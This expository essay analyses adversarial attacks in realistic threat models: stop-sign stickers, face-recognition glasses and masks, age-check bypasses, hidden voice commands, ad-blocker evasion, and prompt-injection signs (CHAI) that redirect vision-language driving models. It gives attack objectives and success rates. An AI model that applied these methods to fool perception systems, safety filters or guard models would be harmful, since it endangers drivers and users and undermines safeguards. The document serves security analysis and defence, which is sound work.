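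An attacker who expects a human to review a banned picture does not need to make the change imperceptible. The reviewer judges the picture by what it shows, and a perfect-looking copy shows it more clearly than a blurred one. Artists who alter their own work to disrupt AI training do want the change to be invisible, so that people can still enjoy the picture.

Pirates, harassers and trolls benefit from subtle changes only if the platform sends uploads to a reviewer because they look tampered with. A rule that flagged heavy noise or thick borders would give them a reason to make less obvious changes. It would also flag uploads from many ordinary users, who crop photographs, add captions and film their television screens without trying to hide anything.

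## Road signs and the easier ways to cause harm

Nobody checks a road sign before a driverless car reacts to it, and a wrong reaction could kill someone. Defence papers usually gave an altered stop sign as their example of an attack. Gilmer and colleagues thought this was a poor example because an attacker at a junction has much easier ways to cause harm.

### The sticker attack

The best-known road-sign attack is described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017). They wanted to make a classifier read a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit by adding a few black and white stickers. A perturbation computed for one photograph would be useless on a road, because the camera may not register tiny changes, a printer can't reproduce every colour, the attacker can't alter the scenery behind the sign, and the distance and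 angle change as the car approaches.

Their method therefore looks for a single perturbation δ that works across many photographs of the sign. It minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ) ].

Each xᵢ is a photograph of the sign. Some are originals taken at different distances, angles and light levels, and others are copies that a computer has cropped, brightened or distorted. J measures how far the classifier's answer f is from the label the attacker wants, y*, and E averages this over the photographs. M is a mask that equals 1 where a sticker may go and 0 everywhere else. Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in photograph i. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, and λ sets the weight on keeping the change small.

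The team chose where to put the stickers by first letting the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a 1-norm penalty that concentrated it in a few places. They then put the mask over those places and shaped it like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and tend to ignore.

The team built two classifiers, one for 17 common American signs and another for German signs with American stop signs swapped in. They photographed the altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They also drove towards it from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, filmed it with a phone and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the speed limit that the attackers had chosen.

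| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary photographs (%) | Frames from a moving car (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with faint changes over the whole sign | American | 100 | 100 |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7 | not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American | 100 | 84.8 |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German | 80 | 87.5 |

These conditions favoured the attacker. The team had full access to both classifiers and cropped every picture to the sign by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign first. With partly random cropping, the abstract-art stickers produced the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, though the label was wrong in at least 90% of cases.

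### The cheapest attack that works

Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the stickers are easy to see and fit the standard rules only if they count as a small change in the 0-norm. An attacker who accepts visible changes can also cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down, none of which requires any knowledge of machine learning. People already knock signs down, and a fallen sign defeats the classifier from every angle and in any light, which the sticker designers had to work hard to achieve.

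The general test is to ask whether a motivated attacker with the same goal would choose the adversarial example over the best attack that uses no machine learning. The answer depends on cost and reliability. One way to compare attacks is by the cost of each day of full effect at one sign:

(F/N + c) / (p·T)

F is the cost of designing the attack, N the number of signs that share the design, and c the cost of installing it at each sign. p is the share of driverless cars the attack fools, and T is the number of days before somebody repairs the sign. The figures below are invented.

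| Attack | F | N | c | p | T | Cost per day of full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock the sign down | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 10 |
| Smear it with mud | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 20 | 0.50 |
| Stickers on one sign | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 80% | 60 | 21 |
| Same stickers on 100 signs | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 80% | 60 | 0.42 |
| Same stickers on 100 signs, few cars fooled | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 5% | 60 | 6.67 |

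For an attacker targeting a single junction, stickers are a much worse choice than simpler methods such as covering the sign with a bag. They become competitive if one design works on many signs, most cars misread the altered signs and road crews leave the stickers in place. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) addresses the first condition with stickers that don't need a new design for each type of sign. The attacker still has to visit every sign, just as they would to cover it with a bag.

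Subtle changes have other advantages that the formula leaves out, though none of them requires the change to be imperceptible. A bag over the sign also hides it from human drivers, who may report it, while stickers leave it readable. An attacker who wants to discredit one manufacturer might want only that company's cars to fail, and a sticker that passes for graffiti is easier to deny than a missing sign.

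The defender has to prepare for crude attacks anyway, because similar problems arise without an attacker. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack the signs they should have, and shops sell shirts printed with speed limits. A car that approaches junctions carefully when it sees no sign is also safer when stickers hide the sign. A false speed limit is harder to handle because the car may speed up in response. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that making a classifier robust to imperceptible changes would be an improvement if it then read ordinary signs less accurately.

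### Tests on commercial cars

Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks, including the 2017 stickers, and tried them on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 whose cameras read road signs. All three attacks were designed to stop a car from detecting a sign. The researchers couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they developed the stickers on two public models instead.

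Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, making five pairings of car and sign. Three attacks and two public models brought the total to 30 combinations. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. The other two each succeeded in all three runs, and one of them used the 2017 method. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, which still read altered speed limit signs correctly. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

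Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars stored a sign once they had detected it. The team showed each car a sign for as little as one second, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still displayed the sign to the driver. An attacker who hides a sign therefore has to succeed throughout the approach, whereas one who fakes a sign needs to succeed only once. If the approach has m stretches long enough for a detection, and the attack works on each with probability x, the chances of success are

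hiding: xᵐ, faking: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 50% and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to research models, with full access to them, and the 2017 stickers' success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. The calculation treats the stretches as independent, which is questionable because the same stickers are in view throughout.

Stored detections can't be the whole explanation, because the only car the attacks fooled did store signs, and the only car that didn't store them resisted every attack. The cars' models probably differed from the public ones in other ways, but the team couldn't check.

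The study measured whether the car displayed the sign, not whether it braked, and three runs at 5 mph are a small sample. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales by five brands, though the team tested only one model from each of four of them. The study does show that an attack's success on research models does not reliably predict its success on a particular car.

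It also suggests that faking a sign is the more promising attack, but an attacker could more easily hold up a real stop sign or wear a shirt with one printed on it. A specially designed poster is worth making only if people nearby must not recognise it as a sign.

### Cones and written commands

In July 2023 the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel showed people how to immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car would stay where it was until somebody removed the cone. This attack costs almost nothing and exploits the car's caution, since stopping is usually safe when something is wrong. Designers can't simply make the car stop whenever it is in doubt, because people could then block it easily.

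Attackers can also use cheap signs against experimental vehicles that rely on vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put readable commands on signs in the vehicle's view, a form of prompt injection. Plain signs didn't always work. One driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians when shown a sign reading "Go Onward" or "Proceed", but it decided to drive on after the researchers changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign.

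The team then searched automatically for the most effective wording, colour, font, size and position, using many pictures of the scene because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture. The attacker needs to query the model beforehand and know its developer's instructions, but doesn't need its parameters. The attacks succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases on the driving system, 72.8% on a simulated drone landing and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle.

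These attacks compare more favourably with cruder methods. A bag over a stop sign only removes information, while a written command can push the vehicle towards an action the attacker chooses. The attacker can also show the command on a removable screen and delete it afterwards.

Ignoring all text would be a poor defence, because vehicles have to read real signs. In one test in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model told to drive ahead turned right because of a billboard with the words "TURN RIGHT". When told to drive forward past a real "Road Closed" sign, it kept going. The paper's defence made the model stop at the closed road.

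A wrong answer from the model doesn't always cause an accident. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that reason in text, in tests where each decision affects what the vehicle meets next. The effect on safety depended on the model and the type of incident. When a model already drove dangerously without an attack, the perturbation occasionally steered it away from the original accident. An attacker may also be able to cause harm without a wrong answer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) uses text in the scene to make a robot's model reason for longer, which delays its response.

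### Managing the risk by system design

If crude attacks are the main danger, a company might do better to improve the system around the model than the model itself. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue for this in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. As in the break-even calculation for CIFAR-10 models, a share p of inputs are attacks that always fool the ordinary model. Here, though, the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones, and its accuracy is z below the ordinary model's accuracy, A. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

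z = A·p.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building, before counting its higher training costs. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build one.

The conclusion is sensitive to the assumption about costs, as they acknowledge. If an error caused by an attacker costs r times as much as an ordinary one, their equation gives

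z = r·p·A / (1 − p + r·p).

In the same example, the robust model is still worth using if it loses up to 8.7 percentage points of accuracy when r is 10, and up to 47.7 points when r is 100. A large r is plausible for a fraudulent loan, where the attacker may move the money out of reach. For road signs, r may be close to 1, because a car that misses a stop sign by accident can cause the same crash as one that misses it because of stickers. An attacker could raise r by choosing the most dangerous junction.

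Kevin Eykholt, the first author of the 2017 sticker paper, also now favours defending the whole system. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers judge defences far more strictly than attacks. Attack papers often assume unlimited access to the model, while defence papers are not allowed to use ordinary security measures such as monitoring. Most attacks send many nearly identical queries, which a monitor can spot. Against a CIFAR-10 model with adversarial training, two standard attacks succeeded in all 100 attempts. When a monitor compared each query with the last 50 and blocked suspicious users, one succeeded 7 times and the other 13.

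Athalye, Carlini and Wagner take the opposing view that artificially limiting an attacker's computing power is meaningless. The 2024 paper's own results partly support them, because an attacker who sent enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones escaped detection almost every time. Eykholt and his co-authors reply that this takes the attacker time and possibly money, and gives the defender longer to react. They concede that a robust model is necessary if the attacker already has a working input.

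That concession matters for road signs because someone who develops stickers on a public model, or on a rented car, sends no queries that the manufacturer could monitor. The manufacturer has to rely on safeguards elsewhere in the system, such as storing signs once the car has detected them and approaching junctions carefully. Road authorities could also help. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) proposes changing the signs so that stickers are less likely to cause a misreading.

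## Face and voice recognition with and without an observer

A face-recognition camera may have a guard standing next to it, whereas a driverless car reacts to road signs that nobody has checked. What an attacker can present to the camera depends on whether a guard is there and what the guard checks.

### Three attackers in front of a camera

Nobody is watching the thief with the stolen phone, so Gilmer and colleagues class his attack as unconstrained.

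In another example, a group on a building's banned list wants to get any one member inside. Cameras throughout the area compare faces with the list. The guards don't know all the banned faces, but they make sure every visitor's face is visible and watch for suspicious behaviour. This is a non-suspicious attack because the group can choose who goes in and what disguise that person wears, as long as the result looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face.

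An impostor at a staffed checkpoint has to get the recognition system to match him to someone on a list of approved people. If the guard compares him with the stored photograph, he also has to look like that person to the guard.

M(t) is the set of appearances that the software accepts as person t, and H(t) is the set that a guard would accept as t. As before, N is the set of inputs that a human would take to be real.

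| Attacker | Who is watching | Appearances that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with the phone of t | Nobody | Anything in M(t) |
| Banned visitor | Guards looking for anything odd | In N, and outside M(b) for every banned person b |
| Impostor | Guard who doesn't compare photographs | In N and in M(t), for some approved t |
| Impostor | Guard who compares photographs | In N, M(t) and H(t), for the same approved t |

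None of these sets depends on how closely the attacker resembles his undisguised self. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a starting input would make sense here only if the defender had seen the attacker's face before the disguise.

The banned group gains from having several members but has to get past many cameras. If a disguise gets past each camera with probability x, there are m cameras, and k members try in turn, the chance that at least one stays unrecognised is

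1 − (1 − xᵐ)ᵏ.

With x = 90% and m = 20, one visitor has a 12% chance and a group of ten has a 73% chance. The group's figure assumes that the attempts are independent. It is likely too high, because guards who catch one member will probably look harder at the next.

### The patterned glasses

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known attack on a face-recognition system, meant to fool the software without alarming people nearby. The paper covers dodging, in which the attacker avoids being recognized, and impersonation, in which the software identifies the attacker as a specific other person.

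"Accessorize to a Crime" first tests attacks on digital photographs in which the attacker could change any pixel on the face. Both kinds of attack, avoiding recognition and impersonating someone else, always succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, so a real attacker could not have reproduced such faint changes. The later attacks therefore put the whole pattern on eyeglass frames, which covered about 6% of the picture, and let it be as strong as necessary.

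To impersonate a person t, they looked for the pattern r that minimises

Σ loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r).

The sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer, so that the pattern works for more than one pose. The loss is small when the software's answer f names the target. TV penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, because cameras blur sharp differences and smooth patterns look more natural. NPS penalises unprintable colours, as in the stop-sign attack, and κ₁ and κ₂ are weights. For dodging, the search instead maximises the loss for the wearer's own name.

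Three of the researchers printed eyeglass frames on glossy paper, at about 22 cents each, and stuck them to real glasses. They stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without exterior windows and took 30 to 50 pictures per session. They had full access to two face recognition systems, one trained on 10 people and one on 143, both trained to recognize the three researchers.

All three dodged the larger system in every picture. They dodged the smaller one in 100%, 97% and 80% of pictures. The man with the lowest rate needed bigger frames, covering 10% of the picture. He was the only researcher in the training pictures who wore glasses, and the team suspects the system had learned to associate glasses with him.

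For impersonation, the team chose the targets at random. An operator can also set a confidence threshold and reject any match below it. The last column counts only the pictures that passed the threshold.

| System | Wearer | Target | Success (%) | Success with threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | White man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87 | 48.48 |
| 10 people | South Asian woman, 24 | Middle Eastern man, 24 | 88.00 | 75.00 |
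| 10 people | Middle Eastern man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16.13 | 0 |
| 143 people | White man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100 | 100 |
| 143 people | South Asian woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16.22 | 0 |
| 143 people | Middle Eastern man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100 | 100 |

A real impostor could pick the easiest target on the list, so choosing targets at random probably understates the danger. The threshold made the two hardest impersonations impossible, but at these settings the systems also rejected about 8% of genuine matches. When the team tried to eliminate false matches on the larger system, that system accepted only 41% of genuine ones.

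They also attacked Face++, a commercial service that returned only the three most likely names and their scores. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. The service then allowed 50,000 free queries a month. This test used edited pictures rather than photos of people wearing the glasses.

### A disguise that also fools the guard

Gilmer and colleagues thought that an impostor at a staffed checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to the glasses, because the disguise would also fool the guard. The table supports their view. The software took a 41-year-old man for Milla Jovovich in most pictures, but a guard with her photograph on the screen would have stopped him. Guards also have reason to compare photographs when there is no attacker, since face recognition makes mistakes on its own.

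The glasses are cheap, and Sharif and colleagues stress that the wearer can deny the attack by blaming the software, which is hard to do in an obvious disguise such as a false nose. They also suit the banned visitor better than the impostor, because the guards don't know the visitor's face and he doesn't need to resemble anyone.

That still requires the glasses to look ordinary. Sharif and colleagues didn't test whether people saw them that way, and the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that they later called the frames conspicuous. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, presented improved glasses for both kinds of attack. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) points out that accessories also fail wherever visitors have to take them off, such as at airports.

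The guard's location also matters. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes an attack that shines infrared light on the attacker's face from a small hidden device. People nearby cannot see the light, but the camera records it. A guard watching the camera feed might therefore notice light that a guard at the door would miss.

### The stolen phone and depth sensing

On a phone, the quality of the sensor matters more than the subtlety of the attack. Adam Speight, smartphone expert at the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that a printed photograph of the owner unlocked 133 of the 208 phones the organisation had tested since October 2022. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Most of these phones capture an ordinary two-dimensional image. According to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026), the Consumers' Association used the same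 method to unlock 92 of 133 phones still on sale.

Apple's Face ID, introduced with the iPhone X in 2017, projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to measure its shape. It compares this depth map and an infrared picture with the owner's stored data. A printed photograph fails because it is flat. Speight describes Google's recent Pixel phones as an exception to the need for depth sensing, because their face recognition is secure enough for payments using only flat pictures.

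In November 2017, a week after the iPhone X went on sale, the Vietnamese security company Bkav announced that it had fooled Face ID with a mask. The mask had a 3D-printed frame, a silicone nose, flat printed eyes and paper tape for skin, and cost about 150 dollars. Fortune's *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple's iPhone X* (2017), a Reuters report, says the mask worked in each of several demonstrations. But Bkav declined to register a face from scratch in front of the reporter, because adjusting the mask could take up to nine hours.

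Face ID updates its stored face when it finds a close match and someone then enters the passcode. A tester who entered the passcode after each near miss could gradually teach the phone to accept a mask. Bkav (2017) said it had never entered the passcode while making its mask. Later that month it showed a second mask, made for about 200 dollars from stone powder, with infrared pictures of the eyes. According to Bkav, this mask unlocked a phone immediately after the owner had registered his face.

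Bkav also sold phones, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Apple FaceID Hacked* (2017) that nobody had independently confirmed that the first mask worked, but he had no doubt that it did. He didn't think it was cause for alarm.

A thief would find the attack much harder than Bkav did, even though his choice of mask is unconstrained. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the phone requires a passcode after five failed matches, after 48 hours without being unlocked, and as soon as the owner locks it remotely. Bkav needed many failed attempts to develop its first mask, and the thief can't practise like that on the stolen phone. He would also have to scan or photograph the owner's face from several angles.

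An attacker might do better to hold the phone in front of its sleeping owner, which requires neither a mask nor a false match. Face ID normally makes this harder by checking that the user's eyes are open and directed at the phone. Apple's figure of less than one in a million for a false match applies to a random person who looks at the phone, and doesn't measure how often a mask would succeed.

### Software in place of the guard

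Companies can also use software to check for masks, photographs and screens. This gives the attacker a second model to fool, but the attack remains unconstrained because the disguise doesn't have to fool a human. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes earlier work on 3D-printed patterns that people can wear on their faces to evade both face recognition and anti-spoofing software.

*Ghost Attack* (2026) adapts Pepper's Ghost, a stage illusion in which a reflection in glass makes a figure seem to appear. The attacker uses consumer electronics to place another person's features over his own in the space between his face and the camera. The attack can simultaneously evade face recognition, anti-spoofing software and detectors of morphs (pictures blended from several faces). It had a high success rate against five open-source recognition models. A guard next to the camera would probably notice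 the equipment.

Online age checks are easier to fool because they don't require a particular face. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, many services have to check whether users are 18 or over. In July 2025, people found they could pass the checks on Discord and Reddit by pointing a phone at a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. According to The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2*, Discord's check required users to open and close their mouths, and Reddit's required them to move their faces. The game's photo mode could do both. A PC Gamer staff member passed Discord's check this way.

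The system mistakenly treated a face on a screen as the user's own. Its age estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, since the character is a grown man. The request to move would have stopped a printed photograph, but not a face the user could control.

A child can also change the age estimate itself. Euronews (2026) reports that a 12-year-old drew a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil and passed as 15. A shop assistant would probably not have been fooled. The story comes from a report by Internet Matters, which surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. Of the children, 46% thought age checks were easy to bypass and 17% thought they were difficult.

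Those figures measure opinion rather than success. According to the Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report*, the most common method of getting around age checks, reported by 13% of children, was to enter a false date of birth. This works only where a service accepts the user's word, so no image model has to make a mistake. In its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*, published in July 2026, the regulator Ofcom described the growth of age checks as unprecedented but wanted the industry to do more.

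An identity check over the internet also has to establish that the pictures come from a real camera. A deepfake is a synthetic picture or video of a real person. An attacker who shows the camera a deepfake on a screen has to cope with glare and the edges of the screen, but if he can feed it directly into the checking software, he controls every pixel. Asking the person to turn their head doesn't help if the attacker can make the deepfake do the same. A human reviewer can observe the check, but sees only the video.

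One remedy is to secure the path from the camera to the software. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the iPhone digitally signs its images and depth maps before sending them to the part of the phone that compares faces. It also randomizes the order of the captures and projects a pattern specific to the device, so an old recording shouldn't match. A website that accepts video from any laptop can't rely on this protection.

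### Commands that people don't understand

An attacker might hide a command in a television advertisement or a voicemail to make a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Echo, unlock a door or buy something.

By 2018 researchers had shown two ways to hide such a command. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues made sounds that people could not understand but that devices interpreted as commands. Such sounds generally keep the features that the speech recogniser uses and distort those that people need. In later work, researchers fooled speech-to-text software by making small changes to ordinary recordings, which left the audio 99% similar to the original.

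The percentage doesn't show whether a listener would notice the change. The listener hasn't heard the original, so the attacker doesn't need an indistinguishable copy, only a recording that sounds normal in that room.

An unintelligible burst of noise could go unnoticed beside a running dishwasher but alarm someone in a quiet bedroom. A nearly unchanged recording may be less suspicious than a brief strange noise, but Gilmer and colleagues say that how much less depends on where the voice-controlled device is. They add that the attacker could also create an innocent-sounding recording from scratch.

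Suppose the device obeys the noise 80% of the time and the altered advertisement 30% of the time (these figures are invented). A listener who becomes suspicious stops the attack.

| Sound | Device obeys | Listener becomes suspicious | Success with a listener | Success in an empty house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange noise | 80% | 70% | 24% | 80% |
| Altered advertisement | 30% | 5% | 28.5% | 30% |

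The advertisement works slightly better than the noise when someone is listening, but the noise works far better when nobody is. In an empty house the attacker needs neither disguise, because he can play a clearly spoken command.

### Spoken replies and confirmation

Disguising a voice command makes sense only if someone is there to hear it and the device won't reveal the attack. Many assistants could reveal it by announcing what they have done. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't mind this reply probably doesn't mind if the command sounds suspicious either, so the attack may be unconstrained.

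An announcement doesn't prevent the action, however. The listener can cancel a purchase, but someone waiting outside needs only a few seconds to get through an unlocked door. It is safer for the device to ask before it acts, because a listener can then say no. If the house is empty, though, a recording can include a "yes" at the right moment, so the attacker can still use any sound.

A spoken code changes the problem more, because the attacker has to know a secret. Without it, a cleverly designed sound is useless unless the code check itself has a flaw. A request sent to the owner's phone has a similar effect, because it makes the owner an observer who can refuse the command even when the house is empty. Both checks take time, and few people would recite a code to turn on a lamp. The designer can reserve them for doors and purchases, where a false command does the most harm.

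## Attacks in which the change must go unnoticed

An indistinguishable perturbation must go unnoticed even when the altered input is compared with the original, a stricter requirement than for a command hidden in an advertisement, which only has to sound normal. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues found no real system whose attacker needed to meet the stricter requirement. Researchers have since proposed several possible examples. The closest are advertisements altered to get past ad-blockers and artworks altered to prevent AI imitation, but neither fits completely.

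Imperceptibility is a binding constraint only if four conditions hold.

- *Somebody looks*: a person sees the input in time to do something about it.
- *The observer knows or expects the original*: someone with the original at hand can spot any visible difference. Someone who merely expects an ordinary picture will accept many different ones, so the attacker needs only a non-suspicious input.
- *Noticing defeats the attacker*: people watching a pirated boxing match notice the thick border and keep watching.
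- *No cheaper visible attack would serve*: an attacker who can put a bag over a stop sign doesn't need a subtle sticker.

### What people notice

In *Hide and Seek* (2022), Liu, Li and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the observer can compare a picture with its original. They recreated 20 published attacks. Half alter a picture to fool a finished model, and the other half are backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the model or its training data so that a certain pattern triggers a wrong answer. Computer science students gave 1,526 responses, each covering 20 pictures or pairs of pictures. Some students saw each picture next to its original, some saw three clean pictures from the same collection, and some had nothing to compare it with.

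| Available for comparison | Altered pictures flagged (%) | Untouched pictures flagged (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9 | 5.2 | 70.7 |
| Three clean pictures from the same collection | 62.2 | 12.5 | 49.7 |
| Nothing | 67.9 | 23.7 | 44.2 |

Students who had no clean samples for comparison caught more altered pictures than students who did, so Liu and colleagues reject the idea that unfamiliar observers are easier to fool. But the students without samples also flagged nearly twice as many unaltered pictures, so they were more suspicious rather than better at telling the two apart.

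One of the attacks applies an Instagram colour filter, which changes almost every pixel. Students noticed the filter 98.6% of the time when they saw the image next to the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time otherwise. They noticed faint noise, mostly with the usual max-norm limit of 8 out of 255, less often than the filter next to the original (62.0%) but more often among clean samples (49.4%). An attacker whose audience has never seen the original may therefore do better with a large, ordinary-looking change than with a small, strange one.

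The limit on the size of a change is only a rough guide to whether people will notice it. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared altered pictures with their originals and rated the difference from 1 (not visible) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average rating was below 2 for limits up to 8 and above 2.5 for limits of 16 and 32. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) points out that an attack leaves visible marks when it has to work reliably against a robust network.

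*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested pictures designed to mislead vision-language models. Participants who knew that some pictures might be altered identified 42% of the altered ones at a limit of 16 and 27.4% at a limit of 8. In a second test, ten people were shown 40 pictures made by four attack methods, all with a limit of 16, and each picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of one method's pictures and about 30% of the pictures from each of two others. These percentages only rank the methods, because every picture was altered and each person had to pick half, but they show that changes within the same limit can differ greatly in visibility.

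A small change can also alter what people think a picture shows, as Elsayed and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues found. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes of at most 8 that fooled one robust model "not infrequently" affected human perception in similar ways. The model's developers observed this but did not test it in a controlled experiment. If it holds more widely, attackers who need to preserve a picture's content will find it harder to fool models whose errors resemble human ones, because a change that fools the model may also change what people see.

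### Adverts that must get past an ad-blocker

Traditional ad-blockers use lists of web addresses and code fragments associated with adverts, so publishers keep changing their pages' code to evade them. A perceptual ad-blocker instead detects adverts by how the page looks. For example, Adblock Plus's Sentinel project looks for adverts in screenshots of Facebook.

*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré et al., 2018) presents perceptual ad-blocking as a "perfect example" of a threat that the small-perturbation game describes well. An ad network has to show the adverts its customers have paid for, so it can't keep trying new ones until one gets past the blocker. It can study the blocker at leisure because the software runs on users' computers. It also wants the page to look normal to visitors.

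The team attacked seven visual detectors. Some look for the AdChoices logo, which marks many online adverts, and others look for the adverts themselves. The table shows some of the results.

| What the detector examines | Alteration | Adverts or logos that escaped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The logo, by perceptual hash | Up to three transparent rows or columns added to the logo | 100 |
| The advert's frame (three neural networks) | Each pixel changed by at most 2 or 4 out of 255 | 100 |
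| A screenshot of the page | A 99% transparent pattern laid over the page by the publisher | 100 |
| A screenshot of a BBC page | Content below the advert changed by at most 3 | 100 |
| A screenshot of a BBC page | One pattern added to all the ad network's adverts, changing pixels by at most 4 | 95 |

The screenshot attacks are the hardest to design, because neither the publisher nor the ad network controls the whole page. The detector proposes 10,647 boxes that might contain an advert, gives each a confidence, and keeps those above a threshold τ. The team looked for a single pattern δ that works on many screenshots x, by minimising the sum over those screenshots of

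Σ_b max(conf_b(x ⊙ δ) − (τ − κ), 0).

Here x ⊙ δ is the page with the pattern applied, conf_b is the confidence for box b, and κ is a safety margin. Suppose τ is 0.5, κ is 0.1, and three boxes have confidences of 0.8, 0.45 and 0.2. They contribute 0.4, 0.05 and 0 to the sum. Once the sum reaches zero, no box has a confidence above 0.4 and the detector reports no adverts. The team made its transparent pattern from 200 screenshots of news sites and tested it on 20 others. The pattern is only 20 kilobytes, and visitors can still click everything underneath.

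Visitors look at the adverts but have never seen the untouched versions. A visitor who notices a faint pattern has still seen the advert, so the ad network has achieved its aim. The advertiser knows the original and may complain if its campaign looks shabby, and the network has to keep the logo recognisable to comply with disclosure rules. The network therefore needs an advert that keeps its content and looks professional, which is a weaker requirement than indistinguishability.

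Publishers also have simpler options. About 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites plant fake adverts to check whether a visitor is blocking them, and a site can then ask the visitor to turn off the blocker or refuse access. Facebook keeps changing the code that displays its "Sponsored" label. Users can't see the changes, but they confuse blockers that read the code. They don't affect a blocker that uses only screenshots. One of the frame detectors missed 21 of 39 unaltered adverts, so some adverts need no alteration. An ad network can't rely on such misses, because it has to deliver all its customers' adverts.

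The evasions researchers have found in practice did not alter pixels. In *WebGraph*, Siby, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) report that real websites already used techniques that defeated AdGraph, a blocker that applies machine learning to web addresses and page structure. They succeeded almost every time against AdGraph but only about 8% of the time against the team's own blocker, which looks for actions such as storing an identifier in the browser. *A4* (2020) also attacks AdGraph and requires the altered page to look and work as before.

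Advertisers accept visible changes when they want to get past a platform's review rather than a user's ad blocker. According to *ARGUS* (2026), they usually replace words with others that sound the same, or blur the picture. They are trying to hide a breach of the platform's rules, so they may care less about appearances than a car manufacturer would.

An ad network benefits from making an indistinguishable change but does not need to. Its case is still much closer to the standard rules than the stop sign case is, because the attacker starts from a given advert and would harm its own business by changing it a lot.

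Tramèr and colleagues also describe an attack by an ordinary Facebook user, who posts an altered picture that makes the blocker hide somebody else's post. The attack works because the detector uses the whole screenshot to judge each part of it. The picture only has to stay online, so it doesn't need to match any original.

### Pictures that other people give to their models

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* describes an attack in which harmless pictures make a safety filter raise false alarms. The attacker, perhaps a competing company, posts altered photographs of landscapes or pets online. Other people download them and submit them to an AI service, for instance to have them edited. The service's safety filter wrongly classifies the request as unsafe and blocks it. If this happens often, customers lose trust in the service.

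The attacker doesn't know what request will accompany the picture, so he tries to make the picture itself resemble unsafe material in the guard model's internal representation. He minimises

−log P(unsafe | x + δ, T) − λ·log[ (1/m) Σ_j exp(cos(f(x + δ), z_j)/τ) ].

The first term rewards a verdict of "unsafe" on a sample request T. In the second, f turns a picture into a list of numbers, z_j is the list for the j-th of m genuinely unsafe pictures, and cos measures how similar two lists are. The parameter τ controls how strongly the closest unsafe pictures dominate this term, and λ sets its weight. Using many unsafe pictures keeps the attack from copying the peculiarities of just one.

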